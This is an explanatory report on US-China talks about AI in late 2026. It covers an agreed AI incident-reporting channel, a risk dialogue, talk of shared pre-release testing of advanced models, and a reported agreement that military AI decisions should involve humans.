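Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at a summit in Washington in September 2026, a few days after officials from both countries had discussed it alongside trade negotiations (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). The leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

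Before the leaders of the United States and China met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. His remark is the closest the dialogue has come to addressing premature release. Shared testing methods could eventually help the two governments agree on which systems count as AGI.

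Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement does not appear in any of the written statements from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Xinhua, China's news agency, reported more generally that Xi proposed working together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). An agreement about military decisions does not limit what companies can sell or publish.

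Neither government seems close to accepting such a limit. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead because he sees it as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

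The incident channel could be useful much sooner, depending on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked in the preview of the talks whether the text defines "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. If the definition included leaks and unexpected releases, a government could use the channel to explain that a company had acted without its approval. It could also warn the other government that an AGI was about to become public, giving both a little more time to prepare.
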